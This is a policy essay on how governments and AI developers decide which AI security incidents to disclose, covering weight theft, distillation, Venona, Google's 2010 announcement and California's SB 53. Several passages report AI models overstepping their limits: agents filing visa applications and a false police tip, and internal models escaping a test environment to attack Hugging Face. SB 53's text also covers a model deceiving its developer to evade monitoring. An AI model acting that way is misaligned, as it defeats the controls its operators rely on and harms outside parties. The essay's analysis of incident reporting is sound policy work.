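# How governments and AI developers should decide what security incidents to disclose publicly

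## What AI security incidents are and who can be told about them

An AI security incident is an event in which someone steals, copies or covertly obtains the technology behind an AI system, or in which an AI system breaks the limits its operator set. Usually only a few people know about an incident at first. They might be a security team that notices strange traffic leaving the company's servers, or an intelligence officer whose informant abroad reports that a laboratory there is running an American company's model. They then have to decide whom to tell, what to say and when. Some laws require developers to report incidents, and some secrecy rules forbid officials from discussing them, but many cases fall under neither, and people have to use their judgment.

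### The kinds of incident

The most valuable thing a developer can lose is a model's weights, the learned numbers that make up the trained model. RAND (2024), an American research organisation, cited reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. A thief who has the weights can run the model without paying for training or obtaining the training data. The thief needs only computers and the model's architecture, which the weights may reveal. The developer then can't refuse the thief's requests or notice misuse. The developer has a fair chance of being the first to discover an ordinary theft, because the weights of a frontier model (one of the most capable of its day) fill terabytes, and a transfer of that size is easier to spot than a stolen password. That chance is lower when the thief is one of the most capable states. RAND judged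 in 2024 that nobody could yet protect an internet-connected model from these states, and an intruder who can defeat a developer's protections can probably avoid detection too. An intelligence service may then be the first to learn of the theft, by finding the stolen copy.

The theft of know-how leaves fewer traces. In *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026) define algorithmic insights as the techniques, methods and design knowledge that materially improve AI systems. They report that between 2012 and 2023, better algorithms halved the computing power a language model needed for a given level of performance about every eight months. An engineer can reveal such an insight in conversation, and a visitor can read it off a screen. The experts they consulted rated human intelligence threats, in which a spy works through people, as highly feasible for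 attackers at every level of skill. A company that loses an insight this way may assume that a rival discovered it independently and never learn otherwise. An intelligence service with a source inside the rival is more likely to find out.

Either of these losses can result from insider espionage, in which an employee or contractor passes material to a foreign intelligence service or a competitor. The company can detect this in its access logs, and a security service can detect it by watching the recipients. Linwei Ding, a Google engineer, began copying confidential files about the company's AI computing systems in 2022. Google's investigators detected him before the government did, but not until December 2023. A federal jury convicted him of economic espionage and trade secret theft in January 2026.

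In distillation, a rival sends a model many questions and trains its own model on the answers, without taking the original model's weights. This usually violates the provider's terms. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026), in a joint report with the House select committee on China, cites federal findings that major Chinese developers used proxy networks and fraudulent accounts to distill American models. The provider tends to notice first because the traffic runs through its own service, but it may need help linking thousands of false accounts to one company.

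In chip diversion, a front company or reseller buys advanced chips lawfully, or appears to, and passes them on to a buyer whom export controls exclude. The manufacturer sees the first sale but rarely the later ones, so customs officers, export investigators and intelligence services usually learn of the diversion before it does. The manufacturer loses no money, because it was paid for the chips, and the injured party is the government whose controls failed.

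Control incidents are unlike theft. Three US agencies published guidance on them in October 2026: the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, the National Security Agency and the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Hoefer (2026) explains in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* that an event counts when an AI agent takes significant uninstructed actions that compromise the limits its operator imposed, even if no one outside the company is harmed. An event does not count if an outsider tricked the agent into it. Earlier NIST slides proposed a broader division, between incidents in which AI is attacked and incidents in which its misuse or malfunction causes the harm.

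The operator of the agent holds the logs and should be the first to know of a control incident, but this has not always happened. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, reported to the government that a model under test had filed 20 incomplete visa applications on a live State Department website in May and August 2026. But another of its models sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police in July, and by Hoefer's account the company did not detect it until late September. In the largest case, the victim was the first to know. Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models, announced on 16 July 2026 that it had detected an autonomous attack on its systems. *Internal Models Escape OpenAI and Anthropic* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) recounts that OpenAI revealed only days later that its own models had carried out the attack.

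Sometimes outside researchers, rather than a company or government, find a security problem. Between July and November 2026, researchers at Dragos, an American cybersecurity firm, sent AI providers nearly two million requests containing secret web links and watched who opened them. According to The Standard's *Data from Chinese AI firm MiniMax accessed by unidentified parties, researcher says*, a link sent to MiniMax, a Chinese developer, appeared weeks later in a workplace chat channel. MiniMax replied that its security software had stored links and opened some of them to check for threats, and that it had found no evidence of disclosed conversations. An outside researcher in this position owes the company no confidentiality and has no secret informant to protect, so the decision to publish is much easier.

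### Five audiences

The smallest audience for a disclosure is the victim alone. A security service that sees an attack coming can give the target a defensive briefing, which is a private warning that a foreign intelligence service is targeting it. But an attack on one company often harms its customers too. In October 2026, criminals broke into Fireworks AI, which runs AI models for other companies. UA.NEWS's *Notion Confirms Leak of User Correspondence Due to Fireworks AI Hack* (2026) reports that Fireworks told its business partners on 2 November, and that Notion, a maker of workplace software, began telling its affected customers on 9 November.

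Peer companies face the same attackers and often rent from the same suppliers, so if told about an incident they can search their own logs for the same traces. For *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), more than 20 experts from industry, government and civil society identified and ranked what the field most needs. They placed trusted systems for sharing threat intelligence and incident reports second in importance, after a national strategy for deterring theft and sabotage, and sixth in cost-effectiveness. The panel was small, and the paper discloses that several contributors work for firms that sell AI security. Sharing is difficult because peers are also competitors, who could benefit from knowing that a rival's best model had been stolen.

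Unlike a developer's peers, a regulator or security agency can investigate incidents, compare reports from companies that do not speak to one another, and pass on a warning without revealing its source. State laws in California, New York and Illinois require frontier developers to report certain incidents, and the federal guidance of October 2026 opened voluntary channels for reporting control incidents and near-misses.

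Legislators in closed session are a wider and more political audience than an agency's staff. They can change the law, redirect funding and question agencies about their conduct, but they may not repeat what they hear. The House committees received classified briefings during their seven-month inquiry and held closed-door roundtables with federal agencies, companies and academic researchers.

The last audience is the public, which includes customers, investors, voters, foreign governments and the thief. Telling the public also tells every other audience, and it cannot be undone. This list runs from the narrowest audience to the broadest, which is not always the order in which they are told. For example, Hugging Face published its notice before OpenAI had said anything about whose models were responsible.

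### Six things a disclosure can contain

An account of an incident has six parts that can be disclosed separately: that it happened, what was taken, how it was taken, who took it, what the evidence is, and what damage it caused. To illustrate, suppose an intelligence service has an informant in a foreign laboratory who reports that the laboratory is running a copy of an American company's unreleased model. The company then traces the copying to a contractor's login at a data centre.

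| Part of the account | The fact | Who hears it | Why them |
|---|---|---|---|
| What was taken | The weights of one named model | The victim | It can check which machines held that model |
| How | A login belonging to a maintenance contractor | Peer companies | They may employ the same contractor |
| On what evidence | The informant's report and the company's logs | The security agency | It has to judge whether the finding is sound |
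| By whom | The foreign laboratory | Legislators in closed session | They can weigh sanctions before anyone makes an accusation |
| With what damage | The laboratory may have gained a year | Legislators in closed session | They decide what to spend on protection |
| That it happened | An outsider copied a model | The public | Customers and voters learn that the risk is real |

In real disclosures, too, some facts come out before others. When Hugging Face first announced its intrusion, it said that an autonomous system was behind it. Conger's *Autonomous Threat* reported that the company did not say OpenAI was responsible. Dragos described its findings in a blog post on 19 November 2026 without naming MiniMax, and its chief research officer later gave the name to Reuters. Fireworks revised its account of what was taken. On 2 November it believed that the intruders had reached only synthetic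 test data. Four days later it warned that they might have real customer records, and on 8 November Notion had a confirmed list of its losses. Early statements about what was taken are therefore less reliable than early statements that something was taken.

The parts of an incident account can be separated, but not perfectly, because publishing one part can reveal something about the others. A thief can learn from even a bare public notice that the theft was detected. An exact description of what was taken can expose an informant if only three people in the foreign laboratory knew which model they had. If a government names a culprit, people are likely to ask how it knows. Whoever decides which parts to publish has to consider what a clever reader could infer from them.

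### Classification and trade secrets

A government classifies information by officially marking it as a secret that only people with a security clearance and a need to know may see. In the United States, the main rules are in Executive Order 13526, which President Obama signed in December 2009. It gives the power to classify to the President, the Vice President, agency heads and other officials whom the President designates, and subordinates to whom they delegate it. Many more employees and contractors copy existing markings onto new documents that draw on classified ones. The official who classifies information must be able to describe the damage that disclosure could reasonably be expected to do to national security, and the information must belong to a listed category, such as intelligence sources and methods. The level (Confidential, Secret or Top Secret) rises with the severity of the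 expected damage.

The order also forbids officials from classifying information to conceal violations of law, inefficiency or administrative error, to prevent embarrassment to a person, organisation or agency, to restrain competition, or to delay the release of information that needs no protection. For example, an agency that knew of a plot against an AI developer but forgot to warn it could not lawfully classify the episode to avoid embarrassment. The ban is hard to enforce, because the file that records the mistake will probably also contain an informant's report, which is a legitimate reason for secrecy. People with authorised access to the information can challenge its classification internally. Outsiders can request a declassification review, but they have to know enough about the document to ask for it.

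Officials have three common ways to release part of a secret finding. They can redact the original document, publishing it with the secret passages blacked out. They can write an unclassified summary that gives the conclusion without details that would reveal where the finding came from. Or they can publish the main text and put the secret material in a classified annex that only cleared readers can see. The House Homeland Security Committee used a classified annex in a November 2026 report. The public table of contents lists it after two open annexes, one of them on the Chinese developer Zhipu and the Chinese military's cyber force, so readers without clearance at least know that it exists.

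Very little of this applies to what an AI company knows about itself. The order covers information that the government owns, controls or produces, or that others produce for it, which normally excludes a private developer's weights. (Nuclear weapons design is a well-known exception, since the Atomic Energy Act can make it secret even in private hands.) American law instead protects weights and algorithms as trade secrets, meaning information that is valuable because others do not have it and that its owner takes reasonable measures to keep secret. The developer needs no official's permission to announce that somebody stole them. It may choose to stay silent for commercial reasons, and it will want to leave out technical details that would give the secret away again.

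Disclosure becomes awkward when some of the facts come from the company and others from the government. A developer may know from its own logs that someone copied a model, and from a classified briefing which foreign intelligence service did it. It can publish the log entries but not the name of the service, and the employees who heard the briefing may not be free to tell their colleagues.

### Whether anyone has stolen a frontier model's weights

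As of early December 2026, no developer or government has publicly confirmed the theft of a frontier model's weights. The closest news report is a *Financial Times* article of 4 December, which Reuters could not verify. According to Daily Sabah's *OpenAI, Anthropic models vulnerable to state-backed hackers*, two people familiar with the matter placed OpenAI and Anthropic at or just below the third of RAND's five security levels. According to newmoney's summary of the *Financial Times* article, protection at that level can stop ordinary criminals but not a capable state, and the reviews assess the companies' resilience and do not find that anyone has taken a model. The chairmen of the House committees write of "stolen intelligence" in their foreword, but they are describing distillation.

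The absence of publicly reported thefts of model weights is weak evidence that none has occurred. A thief who copies weights leaves the original in place, so the developer may not know about the theft. A government that learned of it from an informant would have good reason to say nothing.

Leaks are better documented than thefts because they usually become public. RAND counted at least one case, and arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time leaked irreversibly, and cited Meta in 2023 and the French developer Mistral in 2024. Meta had given its LLaMA model to approved researchers, and within about a week somebody posted the weights online. Mistral's chief executive blamed an employee of a customer with early access. In both cases, people who had authorized access to the weights shared them without permission. Weights can also leak by accident, for example when an engineer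 leaves a storage server open. Once the weights are on a public site, the developer can no longer conceal the leak or what was leaked, and can only decide how much to explain. A thief normally keeps the copy private, so the developer can still decide whether to disclose the theft and how much to say about it.

The Fireworks breaches come closest to a confirmed theft of model weights of any kind. Inc. Russia lists weights among the data that Fireworks acknowledged as compromised, and UNN's *Nvidia-backed startup Fireworks AI hacked for the second time in several weeks* (2026) relays a Bloomberg report that the attackers in some cases reached partially created models. *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches* (Greig, 2026) reports that investigators traced the first breach to a well-known, financially motivated criminal group. But many of the models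 that Fireworks hosts for other companies are open, so anyone can download their weights, and none of these reports identifies whose weights the attackers reached.

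## The arguments for publishing by default and for keeping findings secret

Someone who learns that a foreign laboratory has copied a model can presume either that the finding should be published or that it should stay secret, and expect anyone who disagrees to show why. Hardly anyone holds either presumption without exceptions. Campaigners for open government would not print an informant's name, and intelligence services publish findings when they see an advantage in it. The dispute is about who has to make the case. This matters because nobody has much evidence either way in the first days of an incident, so the presumption tends to decide whether the finding is published.

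### The case for publication

The Moynihan Commission's *Summary of Findings and Recommendations* (1997) is the fullest American statement of this position. Congress had set up the commission, under Senator Daniel Patrick Moynihan of New York, to find out how well the government protected its secrets and whether it had too many. The commissioners treated secrecy as a form of government regulation, except that the public cannot know how much of it there is. They counted about two million federal officials and one million people in industry who could classify information, and an estimated 3.6 million new classification decisions in 1995.

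They still wanted strict protection for informants whose lives were at risk and for intercepts whose loss would leave the agencies without vital intelligence. They argued that officials protect such secrets better when they have fewer to protect. They proposed a law requiring officials to weigh the benefit of disclosure before classifying anything, and to leave information unclassified if they had significant doubt about whether it should be secret. Secrecy would lapse after ten years unless an agency certified that the risk remained.

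Sixteen years later, 22 organisations and academic centres turned the same presumption into a detailed test in Open Society Justice Initiative's *Global Principles on National Security and the Right to Information* (2013). They consulted more than 500 experts from over 70 countries, and most people call the document the Tshwane Principles, after the place in South Africa where they finished it. A government that wants to withhold information on national security grounds must show that the law allows it, that disclosure carries a real and identifiable risk of significant harm, that the harm outweighs the public interest in knowing, and that no milder restriction would be enough. A minister's certificate that disclosure would be harmful is not conclusive.

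Under the detailed provisions, embarrassment to the government carries no weight in deciding whether to withhold information. Harm to the economy may justify withholding it, but the government must give that as its reason and may not call it national security. Officials who hid the theft of a model because the news might lower the developer's share price would therefore have to say so. A company may not cite national security to justify its own silence unless a public authority responsible for national security confirms the claim.

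The Principles are not binding law. A committee of the Council of Europe's parliamentary assembly welcomed them in a report by Arcadio Díaz Tejera, but accepted that well-defined security interests are valid grounds for withholding information. The Principles mainly cover information that public authorities hold or have a legal right to see, which excludes most of what an AI developer knows from its own logs. Governments may also withhold intelligence sources and methods, which would include a spy's report about a stolen model, though they would still have to pass the rest of the test.

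Four arguments underlie these rules. The most familiar is that people cannot defend themselves against a danger they have not heard of. A laboratory that reads how intruders used a contractor's login can check its own contractors the same day. One reply is that a private warning would protect people just as well without informing the intruders. The Cipher Brief's *Helping the AI Industry Secure Unreleased Models is a National Security Priority* makes this argument and urges intelligence agencies to pass what they learn about foreign targeting to AI developers through classified and unclassified channels. Private warnings work when the agency can list everyone at risk, but publication has a real advantage when the same weakness exists in university clusters, small cloud providers and start-ups that no agency has on its list.

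Another argument for publishing is that it lets outside experts examine an incident. *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) gives the example of the attack that OpenAI's models carried out on Hugging Face. Within days of OpenAI's statement, academics, policy specialists and employees of rival laboratories were publicly asking how hard the test environment had been to escape, what incentives the prompts had created, and how long OpenAI had taken to notice. Arnold and Llerena think these questions will improve any further investigation. Government scientists have long worried that secrecy prevents this kind of scrutiny. The Moynihan Commission quotes a 1970 Defense Science Board task force, which found that classifying technical information could easily do more harm than good by stifling critical discussion.

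This seems to me to be the argument whose force varies most from case to case.

Outsiders can do a lot to explain why a model escaped its limits, because many AI researchers have the relevant skills. They can add much less when investigators are using an intercepted phone call to work out which foreign service bribed an engineer. Arnold and Llerena themselves accept that leaks of dangerous information and intellectual property are real concerns. They mainly propose fuller reporting to government under confidentiality rules, with publication where appropriate.

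The people who know about an incident also tend to benefit from keeping it secret. A developer may lose customers and investors if it admits a theft, and it loses nothing by staying quiet unless somebody finds out. Arnold and Llerena add that when reporting is voluntary, companies that report attract more scrutiny than those that do not. Government officials also have a motive for secrecy, since controlling information increases their power, as the Moynihan Commission observed. The Commission also found that agencies had invoked "sources and methods" to withhold material that revealed neither. When the people assessing the danger of publication would be embarrassed by it, outsiders have reason to discount their assessment, although it may still be right in a particular case.

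Finally, the public bears much of the risk. If a thief uses a stolen model to attack hospitals, the victims will have had no say in how well the developer guarded it. Voters and legislators also decide how much to spend on protection and how strictly to control chip exports, and they decide badly if they do not know what has already gone wrong. This argument supports only limited disclosure, because voters need to know that a theft happened and roughly how serious it was, but not the name of the contractor or the wording of the intercept.

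### Google's announcement of January 2010

Google is the best-known company to have published voluntarily. On 12 January 2010 its chief legal officer, David Drummond, wrote on the company's blog that it had detected a sophisticated attack from China in mid-December. He said the intruders had stolen intellectual property and tried to reach the email accounts of Chinese human rights activists. They had also targeted at least twenty other large companies, in fields from finance to chemicals, which Google was notifying. Google would no longer censor its search results in China, he wrote, even if that meant closing its business there.

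Press reports soon put the number of targets above thirty. The software company Adobe announced an attack on its own network the same day, and Juniper Networks and Rackspace acknowledged attacks soon afterwards. Most of the others said nothing, although they had faced much the same attackers at much the same time. The public learned only in 2011 that Morgan Stanley was one of the targets, after hackers stole and released the emails of a security firm that had worked for the bank.

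Google's announcement had practical effects within days. Investigators traced some of the intrusions to a flaw in Microsoft's Internet Explorer that was not publicly known, and the German government's information security office advised people to use another browser. Microsoft had received a private report of the flaw months earlier and planned to fix it in February, but it issued an emergency repair on 21 January instead. Working attack code appeared on public websites before the repair was released, so for about a week the publicity also helped criminals who had not known about the flaw.

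Google never said which intellectual property it had lost. In April 2010 the *New York Times* reported that it included software for the company's password system. In 2013 the *Washington Post* reported, citing current and former officials, that the intruders had also reached a database of American surveillance orders. A foreign intelligence service could use such a database to learn which of its agents the FBI was watching. Advocates of secrecy can fairly point out that Google was right not to mention the database in 2010, but advocates of publication can answer that Google was still able to tell the world about the attack.

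The case is weaker evidence that companies will publish voluntarily. Google already had a dispute with the Chinese government over censorship, and the attack gave it grounds to act. It redirected its Chinese search users to Hong Kong in March and lost most of its position in the Chinese market. That loss could discourage other companies with business in China from disclosing attacks.

### The case for secrecy

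Defenders of secrecy usually point to specific harms that publication can cause, and rarely argue that public knowledge is bad in itself. These harms differ in how much of the information about an incident could cause them and in how long the risk lasts.

Even critics of secrecy accept the argument for protecting sources and methods. The Moynihan Commission cites Aldrich Ames, the CIA officer who sold the names of American informants to Moscow, as proof that exposing sources can get people killed. It adds that the loss of one source may deter others from coming forward. Developers also have methods to protect. If a developer announces that it recognised a stolen copy by marks hidden in the files, the next thief will look for marks. But the argument can be stretched to withhold information that would not expose a source or method. The commissioners wrote in their *Summary of Findings and Recommendations*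 that the public generally does not care how an agency collected information and wants to know what the government did with it. Officials can often release the information without revealing where it came from, unless its content points to the informant.

A premature announcement can also alert an intruder whom investigators are still watching. In September 2020, the cybersecurity agencies of Australia, Canada, New Zealand, Britain and the United States warned in joint guidance that hasty countermeasures can alert intruders that the victim has noticed them, leading them to hide their tracks or do more damage. The guidance concerned technical measures such as blocking an attacker's servers, but a press release would have the same effect. Since 2023, American securities rules have allowed for this problem by letting a listed company postpone announcing a serious breach if the Attorney General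 finds that the announcement would endanger national security or public safety.

How long this reason lasts depends on the case. NIST's 2012 incident-handling guide notes that some organisations let an intruder continue so that they can gather evidence, but warns that delay is dangerous because the intruder may use the time to break into other systems. For a network intrusion, then, this reason should justify secrecy for only days or weeks. Watching a spy can take much longer. The FBI followed Vassili Zarubin, the senior Soviet intelligence officer in the United States, from April 1943 until he left in 1944. *Venona* (Benson and Warner, 1996) records that FBI agents catalogued hundreds of contacts and leads in that time. They would have missed most of these if the FBI had made a public announcement in May 1943.

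A victim's statement may also confirm to the thief that the stolen material is genuine, which is why intelligence agencies routinely refuse to confirm or deny reports about their secrets. Someone who steals a model's weights doesn't need this confirmation, because they can run the model and see how good it is. But an engineer's notes mix failed ideas with successful ones, so a developer that publicly regrets losing a particular training method shows the thief which idea is valuable. Confirmation from the owner would also help someone selling stolen weights convince buyers that they are real. In most of these cases, the developer can avoid the harm by announcing the theft without describing what was taken or saying how valuable it was.

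Prosecutors have their own reasons for silence, since a suspect who reads about the investigation can flee or destroy evidence. Prosecuting a case can also expose more secrets. At a 1978 hearing of the Senate Intelligence Committee, members described a year-long study of leak and espionage cases. Some investigations had stopped because officials legitimately feared that continuing would force them to reveal more classified information. The same fear had obstructed perjury and drug trafficking cases. Congress responded in 1980 with the Classified Information Procedures Act, under which a judge examines secret evidence privately before the trial and can approve an unclassified summary in its place. The Act reduces the conflict between secrecy and prosecution but does not remove it. When the suspect works for a foreign intelligence service and lives abroad, a trial is unlikely, so protecting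 a prosecution is a weak reason for silence.

Publication can invite imitators, either by teaching them a technique or by showing them that an attack can succeed. The attack code that circulated in January 2010 is an example of the first danger, which can be reduced by fixing a flaw before describing it. Showing that theft is possible probably matters less for AI, at least for capable states, because RAND had already said publicly in 2024 that nobody could keep them out of an internet-connected developer's systems. News of a successful theft might still encourage criminals who had assumed they could not steal from frontier laboratories.

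Disclosure also risks accusing the wrong party. In February 1998, intruders broke into American Defense Department computers while American forces were preparing for a possible strike on Iraq, and some officials suspected the Iraqi government. The intruders were two Californian teenagers and a young Israeli who had coached them. Hugging Face also didn't know who was behind the attack on it in July 2026 until OpenAI came forward, and could easily have suspected a foreign government. Both cases are good reasons to delay naming a culprit, but a victim can still disclose the attack itself, as Hugging Face did.

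Most of these arguments for secrecy are reasons to withhold details, but the need to keep watching an intruder and, in rare cases, the safety of an informant are reasons to say nothing at all. Defenders of secrecy reply that even a brief announcement leads reporters to ask who did it and how the government knows, and that each refusal to answer helps a foreign intelligence service narrow down the possibilities. This is plausible for an intelligence agency with one source in one laboratory, but much less so for a developer that found the theft in its own records.

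### Venona

Both sides can find support in Venona, an American project that read Soviet intelligence telegrams of the 1940s. It is a useful test because the government released the documents after about half a century of secrecy, so historians can check who knew what.

Soviet clerks encrypted messages by turning the words into numbers with a codebook, then adding random digits from a pad. The system should have been unbreakable as long as no page of the pad was used twice. But for a few months in early 1942, for reasons still unknown, the Soviet cryptographic centre printed duplicates of more than 35,000 pages. If two messages carry the same random digits, an analyst can subtract one from the other to remove those digits, then patiently work out the two coded texts from the difference between them. American army analysts began on the telegrams in 1943. By the end of 1946 one of them, Meredith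 Gardner, was reading a list of scientists who had worked on the atomic bomb. The project eventually recovered parts of more than 2,900 telegrams.

Secrecy protected the investigations. The telegrams referred to agents by cover names, and the FBI needed years to match these to people. That work led to Klaus Fuchs, a physicist on the bomb project, and through him to the courier Harry Gold and then to David Greenglass and Julius Rosenberg. If the government had announced the breakthrough in 1947, it would have warned all of them. Secrecy could do little for future intercepts, because by 1947 Moscow had already sent nearly all the messages that the analysts would ever be able to read, and the Americans had copies of them.

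Moscow learned of it anyway. In 1945 William Weisband, a Soviet agent, joined the army unit that worked on the telegrams. Benson, of the National Security Agency, and Warner, of the CIA, write that he could have reported by 1947 that the Americans were reading them. Kim Philby, a British liaison officer who also worked for Moscow, received translations in Washington from the autumn of 1949, and his warnings helped some agents to escape. The CIA received its first translations in 1953, more than three years after Philby did. Benson and Warner conclude that the Americans almost certainly missed opportunities to use the material because of the tight restrictions.

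Whether President Truman knew about the decryptions is still in dispute. Moynihan concluded from a 1949 FBI memorandum that nobody told him. A reviewer in The New York Review of Books objected that the memorandum shows only that officials argued over whether to tell him, and Washington Examiner's *The Origins of McCarthyism* reports that the historians Jerrold and Leona Schecter reject Moynihan's reading altogether. Warner's *Did Truman Know about Venona?* (CIA Center for the Study of Intelligence, 2000) describes evidence that in October 1950 the FBI sent the White House a carefully paraphrased finding that Harry Dexter White, a former senior Treasury official, had been a Soviet agent, but no copy has turned up in Truman's papers. Warner thinks it more likely that Truman never heard of the decrypted messages about White than that he ignored them. Either way, Truman was publicly dismissing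 the charges against White and others while his own agencies were collecting evidence for them.

The secrecy also made it harder to prosecute spies. In 1949 the FBI arrested Judith Coplon, a Justice Department analyst whom the telegrams had identified. FBI witnesses could not mention the telegrams, so an agent testified that suspicion had come from a confidential informant. Appeal courts overturned both of her convictions. Theodore Hall, a physicist who had passed atomic secrets to Moscow, never stood trial, probably because the government could not make a case without revealing the project.

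Meanwhile the public argued over Soviet espionage without the best evidence. Some Americans suspected the government of shielding spies, and others suspected it of inventing them. Senator Joseph McCarthy accused officials of disloyalty on flimsy grounds, and the people best able to tell true charges from false ones could not speak. According to Benson and Warner, even experienced intelligence officers without access to the telegrams took the spy cases for hysteria, which probably led some of them to underestimate the threat. *The Cold War*, a historical appendix to the Moynihan Commission's 1997 report, argues that by 1950 the secret was being kept only from the American public, because the Soviet authorities knew or had guessed what the US government had.

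The same appendix gives the best reasons for the silence. Moscow knew that the Americans were reading its telegrams but could not be sure which ones or how many, and that uncertainty had some value. The telegrams incriminated many people, not all of them guilty, and no jury had heard the evidence. Many Americans might have refused to believe it. Benson and Warner add that with a war in Korea and a wider war possible, continued secrecy was "not illogical", even though Moscow already knew.

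It is hard to say whether publication would have calmed the country. Canada offers a partial comparison. In July 1946 its government published an official account of the espionage that Igor Gouzenko, a code clerk at the Soviet embassy in Ottawa, had revealed when he defected. Publishing it did Canada little harm, because the Soviets already knew that Gouzenko had defected. The account settled whether the spying had happened and, according to Benson and Warner, also reduced public tolerance for Communism. A similar release about Venona in 1950 might have discredited McCarthy's wilder charges, or it might have given him a list of names.

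The case for keeping the Venona project secret was strong in the late 1940s, while the FBI was still identifying suspects, and weaker after 1950, when the government knew that Weisband had betrayed the project to the Soviets. The last fifteen years of secrecy are very hard to justify, because the agencies closed the project in 1980 and published the first translations only in July 1995, after the Soviet Union had dissolved.

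### The questions of fact between them

Much of this disagreement is about facts, some of which can be established in a particular case. The most important is probably what the adversary already knows. If the thief has seen the developer revoke the stolen login and question the contractor, he will learn little from a public notice. Advocates of publication tend to assume that the adversary already knows, while defenders of secrecy tend to assume that he does not. The people keeping a secret can be badly mistaken about this. In the case of Venona, the Americans did not know for years how much Philby was passing on.

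The two sides also disagree about whom a warning has to reach. If five companies use a compromised supplier, someone can call all five, but if nobody knows how many use it, only a public notice will reach them. Whether such notices help defenders more than they help attackers is an empirical question, and the 2010 browser flaw suggests that the answer depends partly on whether a fix is ready.

They also disagree about whether the public will believe a finding published without its evidence. Those who expect people to accept a bare official statement will think partial publication is easy, while those who expect ridicule will think it nearly worthless. Google could ask people to believe its account of an attack on its own network. A government that announces a theft based on an unnamed informant's word is asking for more trust, and it may have to choose between exposing the informant and persuading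 nobody.

Finally, the case for temporary secrecy depends on whether people will release a secret once the reason for keeping it has gone. Defenders of temporary secrecy can accept almost everything the Moynihan Commission said about the value of openness, but the commissioners doubted that the facts would come out later. In 1997 the US government still held more than 1.5 billion pages of classified records over 25 years old, and few agencies regarded releasing them as an important part of their work.

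## Confidential reporting to the authorities, with limited publication

A developer that discovers a theft can also tell a public authority everything and the public very little. People who favour this approach think an authority should always hear about an incident promptly and in detail, while the public should hear less, or later, or only in yearly totals. Most AI incident laws passed since 2025 work roughly this way. But the American laws leave a gap, because a developer that loses a model to a spy need not report it until the theft has led to a death or injury.

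### The case for telling an authority first

People describe their own failures more frankly when few others will read about them. An engineer's public account of a theft may be only a paragraph long after the company's lawyers review it. In a report that an agency must keep secret, the engineer can name the contractor whose login the thief used, admit that nobody checked an alarm that sounded, and mark which details are still guesses. Secrecy also reduces fears about intellectual property. *Beyond Predictable Paths* (2026) cites the Biological Weapons Convention as a case where such fears led to under-reporting.

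An agency that hears from every developer can also notice patterns that no single developer can. If three companies each find odd activity on a maintenance contractor's login, each may blame a careless employee. An agency with all three reports will see that the same contractor serves all of them, and can then warn the rest of the industry. In *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), the Frontier Model Forum, the developers' own industry body, treats sharing among companies and reporting to government as distinct but mutually reinforcing.

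An agency will find useful patterns mostly in how incidents happen, and will learn much less from how many there are. Santoro (2026), in *The Denominator Problem in AI Governance*, points out that reported harms could double in a year because systems fail more often, or because companies detect more harms, report more of them or use AI more. For theft, the missing denominator is the number of attempts, most of which nobody sees. An agency could therefore conclude almost nothing from a rise from one theft to two in a year, but if both happened through the same supplier, it would know to contact that supplier.

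In *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026) propose that developers give the public high-level or redacted summaries about the models they use internally, and give regulators and trusted outside reviewers the sensitive details through secure channels. Some facts would go to auditors at once and to the public after a short delay. They acknowledge that developers could still face some embarrassment, since the regulator may dislike what it reads.

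Confidential reporting suits theft better than it suits control incidents, where outside experts have more to contribute. Yet researchers have often concentrated on harm that models cause. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025), for example, deliberately excludes incidents in which outsiders compromise an AI system. Similarly, the American state laws can require a report of an incident that harms no one if a model deceives its developer, but not if someone steals the model.

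### What California's SB 53 requires

California enacted SB 53 in September 2025, and New York and Illinois have since adopted its central definition. It applies to frontier developers, meaning anyone who has trained or begun to train a model with more than 10^26 computing operations. They must report every "critical safety incident". The text in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), an entry in a public database of AI legislation, lists four kinds:

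- someone gains unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, alters them or removes them, and death or bodily injury results;
- a catastrophic risk comes about and does harm, where "catastrophic" means more than 50 people dead or seriously injured, or more than a billion dollars of property damage, in a single incident;
- a developer loses control of a frontier model, causing death or bodily injury;
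- a frontier model deceives its developer to get round controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk.

The clause on weights therefore covers a theft only if it "results in death or bodily injury". Suppose a foreign laboratory copies an unreleased model in March and the developer finds out in April. Nobody has been harmed, so the developer does not have to report the theft to California. In October, criminals who have obtained the copy use it to attack a hospital, and a patient dies. The developer must report only then, and only if it discovers that the attackers used its model. By that time, the authorities have lost six months in which they could have looked for the copy. The injury requirement would still apply to theft even if it attached only to the last item in the clause, because that item is exfiltration,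 which is the theft itself.

California's legislature narrowed SB 53 to address opponents' concerns, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), an analysis for a hearing that September. One change limited certain categories of critical safety incident to those that actually result in harm. Another lowered the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million.

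When the duty does apply, the developer must tell the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering the incident. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. This faster deadline doesn't cover the thefts that the 15-day rule leaves out, because it too applies only to critical safety incidents. *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*, an analysis by the legal research institute LawAI, interprets the 24-hour rule as mostly covering incidents that have already done harm and threaten more.

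The report can be very short. The developer gives the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a plain statement of what happened and whether the company was using the model internally. It need not say how a thief got in, who the thief was or what the evidence is. The developer may file an amended report if it learns more, so an early mistake does less harm than it would in a press release.

The Office or the Attorney General may pass the report to the Legislature, the Governor, the federal government or other state agencies, after strongly considering the risks to trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety and national security. Other developers are not on that list. The public can't obtain the report under the state's Public Records Act because, according to the Legislature, such reports may contain information that could threaten public safety or compromise the response to an incident.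 A developer with annual revenue above $500 million that fails to report faces a penalty of up to $1 million, which only the Attorney General can seek.

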